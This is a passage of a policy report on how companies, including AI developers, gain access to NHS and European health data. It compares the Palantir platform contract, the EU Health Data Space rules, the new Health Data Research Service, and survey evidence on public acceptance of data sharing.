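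On 12 October Byrne published her advice to James Frith, who had succeeded Gill. The National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) recommends giving public and professional trust "substantial weight" when evaluating suppliers of systems that handle health data. Byrne also asks for objective evidence of benefits and limitations, and for action on concerns about lock-in (difficulty switching to another supplier). She strongly supports the programme's aims and did not say whether Palantir should stay.

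On 16 November, Frith announced that the government will extend the contract by two years, to March 2029, and then let it end. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The search for a new supplier will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. It will favour open standards, which make it easier to move between systems. Foreign companies may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

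Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Louis Mosley, who runs its British business, had earlier argued that removing the company would harm patient care and called some campaigners "ideologically motivated", according to *MP rejects Palantir’s claims*, a news report reposted by Salisbury CND. The Good Law Project claimed a victory. Foxglove was warier, and Hegarty (2026) wrote in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the extension looked "disturbingly" like lock-in.

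The timetable may be too tight. If the search begins in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the NHS will choose a supplier in January 2029, two months before the contract ends. If it begins in December, the NHS will choose after the contract has ended. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, told MPs that moving to a new supplier usually takes between one and three years, including procurement. A future minister may well be tempted to use the contract's two remaining one-year extensions.

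### Should a supplier's other business count?

Foxglove objects to Palantir's support for American immigration enforcement and for the Israeli military in Gaza, and to the political views of its chairman, Peter Thiel. None of this involves NHS records, and NHS England says no product on the platform holds patients' immigration status.

Gill told MPs that the NHS could not run procurement on "political preference or opinion", but accepted that proven breaches of British or international law should count. She was right that ministers' own preferences should not, since a government that can bar a company for its founder's politics could let a later government do the same to companies with different politics.

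The law also limits what ministers can do. According to UK Parliament's *Palantir* (2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office, the department checks suppliers against the exclusion grounds in the Procurement Act 2023, which include national security, and decides case by case. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* tells patients that NHS England may not exclude any lawfully established supplier that is able to bid. That is too sweeping, because the Act allows exclusion on some grounds, but unpopularity is not one of them.

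Layla Moran, who chairs the Health and Social Care Committee, made the better argument that patients' distrust of Palantir can make the platform work less well, whatever a minister thinks of the company. According to a Guardian report that an MP cited at the hearing, officials had warned the previous health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to expand the platform and to include GP records locally.

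Byrne's advice fits this argument because it concerns how the NHS evaluates suppliers rather than which companies it bars from bidding. A tender could ask every bidder how it would keep the confidence of patients and staff, and score the answers against published criteria. This approach would probably be easier to defend in court than excluding one company because people dislike it.

Campaigners can create distrust and then cite it as evidence, and Bartlett accuses Palantir's opponents of doing this. An effective campaign could make a deserving supplier lose its contract. Ministers should therefore give more weight to what people do, such as whether clinicians refuse to use the system, than to the volume of complaints. Opt-outs are also evidence, but Byrne's June statement explained that the national opt-out did not apply to the platform because it was only supporting care. She later removed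 that passage as outside the statement's scope and possibly confusing. Patients who opted out because of Palantir therefore mostly withdrew their records from researchers unconnected to the company.

A supplier's other customers can also affect the risk of misuse. If a company sells to police forces or immigration agencies, some of them might want health records, and patients can reasonably ask for stronger guarantees that these customers will never get the records. An AI developer with similar customers should expect the same request, even if it wants the data only to test a model.

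### Can the NHS enforce its terms?

On paper, NHS England guarded against dependence on Palantir. It can export its data at any time, and it owns the common data model, which standardises how hospitals describe things such as dates and beds. It can also take control of the service in an extreme event. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the software the platform runs on.

Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has its own deposit box. A hospital that moves to another vault can take the contents of its box but must leave behind some of the tools it used to build them. He agreed that hospitals that had very little before Palantir arrived are now most at risk of being locked in. These hospitals have also gained the most from the platform.

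This weakens the NHS's strongest sanction, which is ending the contract. Suppose NHS England discovered that a supplier's engineer had copied patient records. It could remove the engineer's access and refer the case to the Information Commissioner, who can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But ending the contract would disrupt work at more than a hundred trusts, and the supplier would know that. The government has stopped using Palantir before, for the Homes for Ukraine scheme, but Thompson warned that leaving this platform would mean halting its development while a replacement caught up.

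Some of the dependence came from poor planning. The original procurement took more than 15 months, so a comparable one would have had to start by December 2025 to finish before the March 2027 break in the contract. NHS England instead planned to finish reviewing the contract in early autumn 2026. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months.

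Hegarty replies that nobody had to replace the platform so quickly, because the contract obliges Palantir to support the service for up to 24 months after termination. If that is right, the NHS could have given notice and kept the platform running until March 2029, the same date the government chose. Giving notice would have made the departure much harder to reverse and given hospitals more reason to stop building on Foundry.

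An established supplier can also lobby to change its terms. In February 2026 a Palantir executive sent Zubir Ahmed, then health minister, a note that called the case for joining up GP and hospital data "unarguable" but acknowledged that "the politics is not straightforward". Campbell (2026), in *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*, points out that ministers had promised Parliament in 2023 to keep GP data out of the national platform. Local NHS bodies are already allowed to add GP records they lawfully hold to their own versions of the platform, so part of what Palantir wanted would not break the promise.

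Greater Manchester's care board has already joined up these records without Palantir. Hennessy, its chief data officer, said the board had spent a lot of time building public trust before connecting GP data, and that it honours opt-outs. Its system combines components from several suppliers, so the board can replace one without rebuilding the rest. A hospital that uses AI could similarly keep its test data and results in a form that works with any developer's model, so that it could drop a developer that broke its terms without starting again.

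## New access bodies in Europe and the UK

The Royal Free and Moorfields each negotiated separately with DeepMind, so patients depended on their hospital to get good terms. Two newer schemes would have companies apply to a public body instead. The European Union has written detailed rules, but most don't apply until 2029. The UK set up an organisation first and is still working out its rules.

### The European Health Data Space

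*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space. Part of the regulation helps patients and doctors get records during treatment, including across borders. Chapter IV covers secondary use and requires each member state to name at least one *health data access body* to decide who may use the country's health data.

Article 51 lists the data that holders must make available, including health records, genetic data, disease registries, clinical trials, biobanks and data from wellness apps. Article 50 exempts only individuals and the smallest firms, and member states can remove that exemption. Once the access body requests data, Article 60 normally gives the holder three months to supply it, and Article 63 lets the body fine a holder for each day of delay. A hospital therefore can't turn a company away because it dislikes it,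 as Moorfields could have done with DeepMind.

This is the part of the scheme most like care.data, which also required doctors to hand over records. But an access body requests data only after approving a particular project, while care.data and its 2021 successor would have collected everything first.

Article 105 sets the dates:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | States must have named their access bodies, and the European Commission must have set application forms and technical standards for secure environments |
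| 26 March 2029 | Most of Chapter IV, including applications, permits, fines and the opt-out |
| 26 March 2031 | Access to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU, such as the UK, can join the cross-border network if they offer EU users equivalent access |

### From application to data permit

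Under Article 67, a developer must name everyone who would see the data, describe the data it wants, explain the expected benefit and say what computing resources it needs. It can request data from several countries in one application, but each country decides whether to grant access to its own data.

The access body checks the purpose against Article 53. Only public bodies may use the data for public health surveillance, policymaking or official statistics. Companies will mostly rely on the scientific research clause, which includes product development and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit users such as patients and health professionals. A tool that reads scans should qualify much more easily than a general-purpose chatbot.

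Article 53 treats access for training and access for evaluation alike, although evaluation can expose far less data. Article 69 offers a lighter route, the health data request, in which the access body analyses the data itself and returns only anonymous statistics. This would suit a developer that only wants to know how many tumours its model misses, but the article does not clearly oblige the body to run a company's model.

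Article 54 bans using the data to advertise, to make decisions that harm the people it describes, to deny them insurance or raise their premiums, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. The insurance ban would have dealt with one of the main complaints about care.data. It is less clear whether the ban applies if a company trains a diagnostic model, as its permit allows, and later sells it to an insurer. The insurer might never access the original data.

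If an application meets the criteria in Article 68, the access body must issue a *data permit*. The permit sets out which data the developer may use, for what purpose, for how long and at what price, and who may see them. It can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once for up to ten more.

The body must consider the applicant's expertise and security, as well as national security and public order, but not whether the public would accept the applicant. A lawful company as unpopular as Palantir would presumably get a permit if its project qualified. But rivals can apply for the same data on the same terms, which should ease Powles and Hodson's worry that the first company to get hospital records would shut out everyone else.

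### Inside the secure environment

The developer never receives a copy of patients' records. Article 73 requires it to work in a secure processing environment, which is the regulation's name for a trusted research environment. Only people named in the permit can log in, and the environment keeps access logs for at least a year. The developer may download only non-personal data, and the access body reviews each request first. UK Biobank had no such review when people exported its volunteers' records.

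Article 74 makes the developer the data controller for its work in the environment, so a company in DeepMind's position could not argue that it was only the hospital's processor.

The publication rules are also better than those at INSIGHT, the Moorfields database whose advisory board does not appear to publish its recommendations. Under Article 57, access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them and publish permits and refusals within 30 working days. Article 61 gives users 18 months after they finish using the data to publish their results. Companies will probably argue over how much this requires them to reveal about a commercial model.

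Fees under Article 62 must be proportionate to the cost of providing the data, and can include the hospital's costs in preparing it. States can offer discounts to universities, public bodies and very small firms. The article doesn't provide for a share of a product's revenue, so a hospital whose scans were used to build a profitable product would recover little more than its expenses.

The penalties are much heavier than anything the Royal Free or the Xianyu sellers faced. Under Article 64, a user who takes personal data out of the environment, tries to identify patients or uses the data for a banned purpose can be fined up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The access body can also revoke the permit and seek to exclude the user for up to five years. But a fine based on turnover may not deter a temporary employee with a borrowed login any more than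 UK Biobank's contracts did.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that the new European rules need practical accountability for what users do with data after they get access. The regulation lets access bodies hold users to account, including by auditing them. However, the Commission has until March 2032, three years after the first applications, to publish guidelines on enforcement, so countries may at first punish the same offence quite differently.

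### Deadlines and Finland's experience

An access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the data holder has three months to supply the data, and the body then normally has two months to make the data available. The total is eight months, or 14 if the body and the holder each take the three-month extension the regulation allows.

Finland already has a similar system. Its permit authority, Findata, was set up under a 2019 law and began issuing permits in 2020 for research that combines health and social data from several holders. Researchers analyse the data in approved secure environments. They have complained about slow decisions and the cost of those environments, which is hardest on small academic projects.

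Findata shows that a single permit authority can become a bottleneck. Article 59 of the European regulation at least makes delays visible by requiring each access body to report its average time from application to access. The same requirement would have been useful for OpenSAFELY, whose applicants were still waiting months after NHS England's own deadline.

### The opt-out and its exceptions

The regulation doesn't require patients' consent, but Article 71 lets anyone opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and change their mind later. States must make both easy. In principle, this is much simpler than England's two opt-outs.

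The opt-out has three important limits:

- It doesn't affect permits that already exist. Someone who opts out the day after a permit is issued could have their data used under it for ten years, or possibly 20 if the body extends it.
- It works only if the holder can tell which records belong to the person. A hospital doesn't have to keep identifying details just so that it can honour opt-outs.
- States may pass laws that override it for certain public purposes.

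The override is a compromise between patients who want a real choice and researchers who fear gaps in the data. Public health bodies and others acting for a public authority can use it only if they need the data for public health, policy, statistics or research of important public interest, and have no other timely and effective way to get the data.

A company training its own commercial product should not qualify for the override, but a company commissioned by a health ministry to build a model might. This distinction is reasonable, since the case for overriding an objection is much stronger in an epidemic than in product development. But "important reasons of public interest" can be read broadly, and a patient who is told they can opt out will not expect an exception for research. States that use the override should mention it on the opt-out form, because England's experience suggests that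 people who discover such exceptions later will feel cheated.

States may also adopt stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, wellness apps and biobanks. A developer could therefore face different rules in each country even with a single application.

### The Health Data Research Service

The UK's Health Data Research Service (HDRS) grew out of the Sudlow Review, which found access to British health data fragmented, slow and complex, according to the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026). It is a government-owned company that covers all four UK nations. In January, the UK government (2026) announced the appointment of Dr Melanie Ivarsson, who led clinical trials of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, as its chief executive.

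Ivarsson and the HDRS chair, Baroness Blackwood, explained their plans to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June. According to the transcript, *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), the government is providing £500 million over five years and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, is providing £100 million over the same period. About half of the first year's money goes to maintaining existing systems, including OpenSAFELY and the regional secure data environments. HDRS is meant to cover its own costs by about 2030.

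Blackwood also chairs Genomics England, but told the committee that she would step down at the end of the year, partly to avoid a conflict of interest. She declared a seat on the board of BioNTech, a drug company, as well. HDRS hopes to attract drug companies as customers, so she will presumably have to stay out of some decisions.

HDRS offers companies a "single front door", with access in weeks rather than months or years. It will start with GP, hospital, prescription and death records, and add more complex data later. It also aims to help companies find suitable patients for clinical trials and monitor drugs and devices already on sale.

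Companies will pay at least the full cost of the service. HDRS is also considering whether to seek intellectual property rights, which could give the NHS more than Article 62 gives a European hospital. As of June, it had not decided what to charge or whether to offer British start-ups better terms.

NHS England's *Health Data Research Service* promised the first services by the end of 2026, but in early December the service had not yet opened and still described itself as "being built". The eleven research projects it announced that month mostly link data that the NHS holds separately. University College London will connect 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records, and Leeds will combine tissue from 1,500 bowel cancer cases with clinical and genetic information. Great Ormond Street is leading a comparison of children's treatment across 14 hospitals, and a project in North Thames aims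 to improve how the NHS records rare diseases.

### What HDRS has told the public

Ivarsson told the Lords that she had spoken to about 250 people and groups in four months. Patients had told her they did not want to be "a box to be ticked", and she plans to include them on advisory committees. Blackwood wants an arrangement like the one at Genomics England, where participants' views reach the board.

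Lord Winston, a committee member, thought they were "a little bit too sanguine" about public trust, and he had a point. Blackwood said that over 90% of Genomics England's patients with cancer and rare diseases agree to research, and that healthy families asked about sequencing their newborns agree at a similarly high rate. She also cited UK Biobank as proof that the public can accept commercial use. But all of these people were asked first, while HDRS plans to start with de-identified records of people who were not. The planners of care.data likewise assumed that trust among people who are asked extends to people who are not.

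Ivarsson said companies may train AI models on health data, but only inside secure environments with an airlock. HDRS would audit all activity and review outputs before release. She compared this to a reading library rather than a lending library. HDRS was also talking to the government about access to computing power, without which developers of large models could make little use of the permission.

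### medConfidential's objections

medConfidential's *The new Health Data Research Service could be good* (2026) gives the new body more of a chance than the title of most of its publications would suggest. It supports HDRS continuing OpenSAFELY, but has three main worries.

medConfidential's first concern is that HDRS may use the records of people who have opted out of research, because the health department will make that decision for HDRS. An advertisement for the top jobs at HDRS said that decisions would be "directly accountable to Ministers". medConfidential also wants a single public register of every use of NHS data, so that people don't have to learn about projects like Foresight from press releases.

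It would also close most of the regional secure data environments. It alleges that London's environment reuses GP records collected for direct care and ignores opt-outs, and that its operators won't say who buys access. If this is right, HDRS is now paying to maintain an environment with some of the faults HDRS was created to fix.

HDRS does not appear to have answered medConfidential directly. In June, Ivarsson defended the regional environments, saying they had done valuable work to build trust locally, and said HDRS was reviewing how they operate. She said she was working with the government on opt-outs and wanted people to understand what they were opting out of, but she did not promise to exclude the records of people who opt out. When a peer came close to asking whether the Health Bill's opt-out needed amending, Blackwood replied that this was not a question for HDRS. That is constitutionally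 correct, but it supports medConfidential's suspicion about who will decide.

### A request for a million chest X-rays

Suppose a company wants a million chest X-rays, with the diagnoses that followed, to train a model it will sell to hospitals.

| | European Health Data Space | HDRS |
|---|---|---|
| When it could apply | March 2029 | No date announced for images |
| Who could refuse | The access body, on grounds set by law | HDRS, and probably each hospital as data controller |
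| Patients who have opted out | Left out if the holder can identify their X-rays | Not settled |
| Where training happens | A secure environment | A secure environment |
| What the company pays | A fee based on cost | At least the full cost, perhaps with a share of intellectual property |
| Penalty for taking records out | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and possible exclusion | Fines under data protection law; HDRS has announced no penalties of its own |

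In Europe the purpose would probably be acceptable, and the company would mainly have to justify how much data it requested. Article 66 limits access to the data a project needs, so an access body could ask for results from a smaller batch first, as Moorfields might have done with its eye scans. The company would also have to explain why anonymous images would not be enough, perhaps because it needs to follow the same patients over time.

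In the UK the company would have to wait for HDRS to add images, which its initial data don't include, or approach hospitals directly. The heart scan project may show how to add them. The hospitals would have more freedom than European ones to refuse or bargain. Depending on how well they negotiated, they might get free use of the finished product, as Moorfields did, or sign something like the Royal Free's eight-page agreement.

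Both schemes leave open whether the company could take the trained model away. In Europe only non-personal data may leave, and a model that can reproduce a patient's X-ray might not qualify. HDRS says only that it will review outputs. medConfidential thinks researchers should take out what they have learned and leave the model behind. That works for a finding that a doctor can read and act on, such as which patients benefit from a drug, but not for software that reads X-rays, because the model is the product.

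A company that learned this only after training would have wasted a lot of money, and the access body would be under pressure to release the model. It would be better to decide before training which privacy tests the model must pass. Article 68 allows an access body to put specific conditions in a permit, and HDRS could write the same conditions into its contracts.

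## Which arrangements kept public acceptance

The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) still has to decide how patients can refuse and who will check its decisions. Eight earlier schemes settled those questions in different ways. Experience with those schemes, together with surveys and citizens' juries, suggests that most people will accept research on their records without being asked individually, but expect a clear public benefit, a way to refuse, and a check by someone independent of the people who want the data.

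| Scheme | Who approved access | What people heard, and when | Could they refuse? | Where the data stayed | Who checked | Sanction after a breach | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data | NHS England, under powers from Parliament | A household leaflet, shortly before the planned start | Yes, but one objection did not work until 2016 | Central database, with copies for buyers (planned) | The body releasing the data | None; no national collection | Closed in 2016 |
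| 2021 GP collection | NHS Digital, under the same powers | Six weeks' notice, no letters | Yes, by a deadline | Central database (planned) | A panel including doctors' bodies (planned) | None; it never began | Still on hold |
| Royal Free and DeepMind | The hospital | Nothing until after the transfer | Only after the transfer | With DeepMind | Nobody outside, beyond a security self-assessment | A formal promise to change; no fine | App went into use, later moved to Google |
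| Moorfields and DeepMind | The hospital; an ethics committee for linked scans | An announcement and public event, after the first approval | Future research only, all or nothing | With DeepMind, then Google | Ethics reviewers, before the transfer | No known breach | Research published; no routine use six years later |
| OpenSAFELY | NHS England, advised by doctors' bodies | A public log of the code each team runs | Partly; the national opt-out does not normally apply | With the GPs' software suppliers | Output checkers and an oversight board | No known breach | Extended beyond Covid-19 as a pilot |
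| UK Biobank | The charity itself | Consent terms on joining, 2006 to 2010 | Yes; they volunteered and can withdraw | Copies with researchers, later a cloud platform | The charity, but nobody checked exports | Bans on four hospitals | Platform closed in April 2026; staged reopening |
| Foresight | The research programme's own board, including the NHS | A press release, after training had begun | GP data only, through a Type 1 opt-out | NHS England's secure environment | Output checkers; independent advisers did not see the project | No published finding | Paused since May 2025 |
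| Federated Data Platform | NHS England | Published documents, one of them wrong about access | No; the national opt-out does not apply | An NHS-controlled platform that Palantir supplies | NHS England, which audits its own logs | An apology; no penalty | Contract ends in March 2029 |

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six arrangements, especially since the arrangements are used together. OpenSAFELY, for example, has strict software, doctors' representatives who comment on studies, and a public log. Nobody has run a version without one of these to find out which matters most.

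Most of the eight are also well known because something went wrong. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which gets GP records from practices that agree to take part, attracts far less attention, as do many local schemes. If some of these also have weak oversight and nobody objects, weak oversight explains less than the table suggests. Nearly all the evidence comes from England, where one health service treats almost everyone. Patients who deal with private insurers might be more suspicious, or more used to companies having their records.

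OpenSAFELY, the clearest success, started with an advantage. Its first study examined who was dying of Covid-19 during the pandemic, so hardly anyone needed to be persuaded of its purpose. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) compares news coverage from 2019 and 2020 with coverage from March 2025 to June 2026, and concludes that the goodwill of the pandemic has "largely dissolved". This finding concerns the media rather than the public. Doctors' organisations also continued to back OpenSAFELY when it expanded in 2025, so the emergency can't fully explain its success.

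### What people accept from companies

The largest British study of commercial access to health data, Ipsos MORI's *The One-Way Mirror*, dates from 2016. Earlier polls had found that people disliked private companies having their records, but the Wellcome Trust suspected that their views depended on the company and the purpose, so it commissioned the study. The research included 16 workshops with 246 people, including doctors and patients with long-term conditions, and face-to-face interviews with 2,017 adults across Great Britain.

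Workshop participants discussed examples such as a study of a drug's side effects and an insurer's use of hospital data to set premiums. They always asked first why someone wanted the data, then who they were, then what kind of data it was, and finally how they would keep it safe. If a use had no public benefit, participants rejected it at the first question, however good the security was. They assumed that any respectable organisation would store the data securely, so they gave little credit for it.

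Survey results suggest that people tolerated a company's profit motive if the work was useful. When the purpose was research, 54% of respondents supported companies' access to health data and 26% opposed it. When the purpose was to set insurance prices, 26% supported it and 44% opposed it. People also found it about as acceptable for a drug company to study a drug's side effects as for a regulator to do so. They rated the regulator 3.65 out of 5 and the company 3.55, and the difference was not significant.

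Ipsos MORI then put a different trade-off to each half of the sample. In one half, 61% preferred companies to do the research if it might produce new treatments, while 25% would rather lose the research than let companies have the data. In the other half, 54% wanted the NHS to ask patients' permission even if this meant some research never happened, while 34% preferred the research to go ahead without it. People were therefore more willing to compromise on who did the research than on whether patients were asked, even though the data had no names or addresses.

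Another experiment tested safeguards by describing a different one to each group. With no safeguard mentioned, 49% agreed to companies having the data. Mentioning any one safeguard raised agreement to between 56% and 64%, with no statistically significant differences between the safeguards. Knowing that somebody has taken precautions seems to reassure people, but the survey doesn't show which precautions the NHS should take.

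### What people decide when they have time

Only 16% of these respondents said they knew a fair amount or more about how companies used health data. Awareness remains limited, according to Understanding Patient Data's *State of the Nation* (2026), and policy is changing faster than the public's understanding of it. Deliberations address this lack of knowledge by giving a smaller group several days to hear from experts and debate.

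One of the largest took place over two weekends in February and March 2020, when 100 Londoners spent four days on the question. Ipsos MORI and the King's Fund, a health think tank, ran it for OneLondon, a partnership of the capital's NHS bodies and local government. According to OneLondon's *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data* (2020), almost all of them agreed that London's health organisations should combine de-identified records for planning and research. They attached conditions, including these:

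- Insurers get no access at all.
- Companies pay at least what it costs to maintain the data, and richer companies pay more. The NHS also shares in the profits, the intellectual property or the resulting products.
- Patients keep the national opt-out and can opt back in.
- The NHS publishes an annual report, in plain English, on who used the data, why, and what came of it.
- Two or three members of the public sit on the boards that make decisions, and others replace them every three years.

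Participants became more supportive as they learned more, but they still thought that policy should respect people who did not want their data used. According to OneLondon, the organisers used their own judgement to pick participants who met set criteria, rather than choosing them at random. The result also warrants some caution because the partnership wanted to join up the records, although an independent group oversaw the design.

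London's five regional care systems then agreed on a single set of data rules, according to OneLondon's *How we use your health and care data* (2023). A research hub in north-west London set up a standing advisory group made up entirely of members of the public, as HDR UK's *How North-West Londoners have helped shape how their health data should be accessed for research* describes. But medConfidential now alleges that those running London's secure data environment ignore opt-outs and will not say who buys access, which would mean London has abandoned two of the conditions its citizens set.

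In spring 2021, three citizens' juries considered data sharing during the pandemic. Their sponsors included the National Data Guardian and NHSX, then the NHS's technology unit. Laverty, Jones and colleagues point out in *The power and promise of transparency* (2024) that the government had introduced new data collections under emergency laws with very little public consultation. Of the three pandemic schemes they considered, jurors supported OpenSAFELY most strongly, ahead of a fuller version of the summary record and a national Covid-19 data store.

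OpenSAFELY's team took part in the process and was "thrilled" to be asked, according to the Bennett Institute (2021). Their involvement doesn't discredit the result, since somebody has to explain a scheme to jurors. But the juries judged the schemes during the emergency that had produced them, and might be less favourable now.

A separate set of juries that year discussed how to govern data in a pandemic. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) records a warning from them against using technology to profile people or predict their behaviour. Foresight predicts illness, which is not quite what the jurors had in mind, but its developers could not have assumed that jurors would make that distinction.

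### Technology companies and AI training

Recent surveys suggest that people are warier of technology companies than of drug companies. In May 2026, Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 UK adults and found that 47% supported the NHS working with research organisations, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. Support for drug companies had fallen six points since the previous wave in February and March. 45% supported using patient data for research, but only 35% supported using it to develop AI and digital tools.

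King's College London asked more directly about training in a March survey of 2,093 UK adults, reported in *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026). If the data could not identify them, 49% of men and 32% of women were comfortable with the use of their NHS data to train AI, which suggests about 40% overall. If the data could identify them, the figures were 41% and 24%. Removing people's identities therefore raised the share who were comfortable by only about eight percentage points. Most of those who were not comfortable must have had some other objection or doubted that the data would be unidentifiable.

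An older Health Foundation poll of more than 7,000 people was more encouraging. According to THIIS's *Health Foundation reveals 57 per cent of the public would share personal health data for NHS AI*, 59% were willing to share data about their eyes, but only 44% would share data about their sexual health. The wording probably explains much of the gap with the King's survey, because respondents were asked about particular kinds of data for AI in the NHS. Understanding Patient Data has also found that people support specific examples of data use more than data use in general. A developer can't fairly cite the 59% figure as support for a general-purpose model that it plans to sell outside the NHS.

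Averages also hide large differences between socioeconomic groups. Pharmacy Business' *NHS digital shift* reports that people in the two lowest groups were much less willing to share data for AI. In 2015, Ipsos MORI similarly found that 62% of people in the highest groups supported companies' access for research, compared with 46% in the lowest. If people in the lower groups also opt out more often, a model trained on the remaining records could work worse for them, though the 2021 figures showed no clear link between opt-outs and deprivation.

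Focus groups help explain why the same person can give different answers. Rachel Kuo and colleagues at the University of Oxford held eight online groups with 41 people, according to AcademicJobs' *UK Public Support Health Data Sharing AI Research*, and published the results in February 2026. Participants would support data sharing for AI if it was open, well governed and useful to the public, with meaningful consent. One woman quoted by the University of Oxford had many reservations with her "person-hat" on, particularly about companies, but as a patient she would share her data with almost anyone who could speed up treatment for her condition.

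### Opinion and conduct

People often do something different from what they tell pollsters. In the May 2026 survey, 27% thought they had opted out, about five times the share who actually had. Of those comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out, so it is hard to treat either answer as a settled view.

News about Palantir allows a rough comparison between what people say about opting out and what they do. A third of survey respondents remembered seeing such news, and 41% of these, or about 13% of all adults, said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. The health minister's figure of 60,000 new opt-outs in four months is about 0.1% of patients in England. The periods don't match exactly, and some respondents had presumably opted out already, but the first percentage is roughly 100 times the second.

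Even more surprisingly, 43% of people who remembered news about UK Biobank said it had made them more supportive of the use of patient data, only weeks after sellers had offered volunteers' records online. Some were probably thinking of news about the project's research rather than the listings.

What people do is also imperfect evidence of whether they accept a scheme. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people had lodged legal objections to the Federated Data Platform by September 2026. Lodging an objection takes more effort than answering a poll, but the count includes only people whom campaigners reached. Most patients have never opted out of or objected to anything, or heard of most of these schemes, so nobody can tell from their silence whether they approve.

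### Is individual consent necessary?

The Royal Free case seems to support this claim, because the hospital relied on consent that patients had never given and the Information Commissioner found against it. The findings that 54% wanted the NHS to ask permission and that three-quarters of GPs wanted care.data to ask first also support it. Participants in the Wellcome Trust workshops wanted genetic data shared only with explicit consent.

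But the Commissioner thought the Royal Free could have run its trial lawfully, and doing so would not necessarily have required asking 1.6 million people for consent. OpenSAFELY, the Moorfields research and the pandemic collection of GP records all went ahead without individual consent and met little resistance at the time.

People who study the question usually stop insisting on consent. Participants in the Wellcome Trust workshops tended to say at first that researchers should always ask, then changed their minds when they saw projects they wanted to happen that could not practicably get everyone's agreement. Two earlier juries of 18 people in Manchester preferred an opt-out, according to Digital Health's *Citizens’ juries back opt-out for health data*, and many sceptical jurors moved towards sharing data for the public's benefit with proper controls.

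So most research does not need consent, but it probably does need to give people some way to refuse. The London participants wanted to keep the opt-out even though they supported the research. In the King's College London survey, between 58% and 63% wanted advance notice and an opt-out for each of four uses of AI in NHS patients' care. People might well be stricter about training AI on their data.

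OpenSAFELY's public support has a weakness. The service does not normally have to exclude patients who have registered the national opt-out, and probably few of them know this. The National Data Guardian's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025) warns that exemptions mean the opt-out "no longer reflects what many believe it offers". Prominent news coverage of the issue has not yet tested OpenSAFELY's public support.

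### Is consent enough?

UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to share their data with researchers around the world, including companies. In the month after the listings became public, fewer than one in 1,500 of the volunteers it could contact asked to withdraw. No scheme without consent has kept public acceptance so well after such bad news. The 2026 arrangement that passes GP records to studies whose participants have consented has also caused far less controversy than the 2021 collection of GP records.

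But the volunteers' consent did not stop a temporary hospital employee from exporting their records, and it did not keep the platform open. The government wanted the platform shut, and the bodies that supply NHS data had to be satisfied with its security before it could reopen. Consent is a good reason to include someone's record, but researchers still need to protect the record and account for what they do with it.

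### Can a secure environment replace consent?

OpenSAFELY is the strongest evidence for this claim. Doctors and campaigners who had fought care.data accepted a system that covers almost every patient in England, largely because nobody receives a copy of the data and hardly anyone can see a patient's record. UK Biobank's losses also support the claim, because output checks would have made them much less likely.

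Foresight is evidence that keeping data in a secure environment is not enough to keep public acceptance. The records and the model stayed in NHS England's secure environment, and even medConfidential accepted that the project could have been done safely. The GPs objected that nobody had told them their patients' data were training an AI model. The Federated Data Platform is not a research environment, but its records also stay under NHS control, and that has not satisfied the people who object to Palantir.

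This is because a secure environment answers only some of the questions that people asked in the Wellcome Trust workshops. Of the four, it answers how the data will be kept safe and partly answers what kind of data users see. It doesn't answer why a company wants the records or whether that company deserves them, so a patient can trust the security completely and still object to the company having access.

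A secure environment can therefore make individual consent unnecessary when people already accept a project's purpose. They accepted Covid-19 research but not "a single model for all diseases", at least not before somebody had made the case for it.

### Does independent oversight matter more than either?

OpenSAFELY again provides the best evidence. GPs' representatives comment on individual studies, NHS England publishes their minutes, and anyone can look up which code a team has run. Foresight used the same kind of GP data in a secure environment but without comparable scrutiny, and it lost the support of the same doctors' organisations. Of all the cases, these two come closest to a fair comparison, but they also differed in purpose, and AI may have alarmed people whatever the process.

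Independent advisers declined to support four of the eight projects waiting behind Foresight, which suggests such scrutiny would have made a difference. The London participants and the focus groups on AI also asked for openness about who uses the data.

A health data scheme can survive for years without publishing its decisions. Moorfields Eye Hospital had an ethics committee but published little about its terms with DeepMind, and INSIGHT, the eye-scan database there, does not appear to publish its advisory board's recommendations. Neither the partnership nor the database has suffered a serious public backlash, though that may be only because few people were paying attention. DeepMind's reviewers did publish a critical report on its health work, but they could not stop the company from moving its Streams app to Google, and their panel was disbanded when it did.

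Oversight also fails if the overseers have bad information. The National Data Guardian and the Information Commissioner's staff are independent of NHS England, but their advice on the Federated Data Platform was unreliable because the platform's paperwork misstated who could see identifiable records.

Publishing an advisory group's minutes can affect public acceptance even though hardly any patients will read them. GPs, campaigners and journalists do read them, and patients hear from these people when something is wrong. In research for the National Data Guardian, people valued openness about data use even when they had no interest in the details themselves. Carter and colleagues found something similar with consent forms, which reassure volunteers who barely read them.

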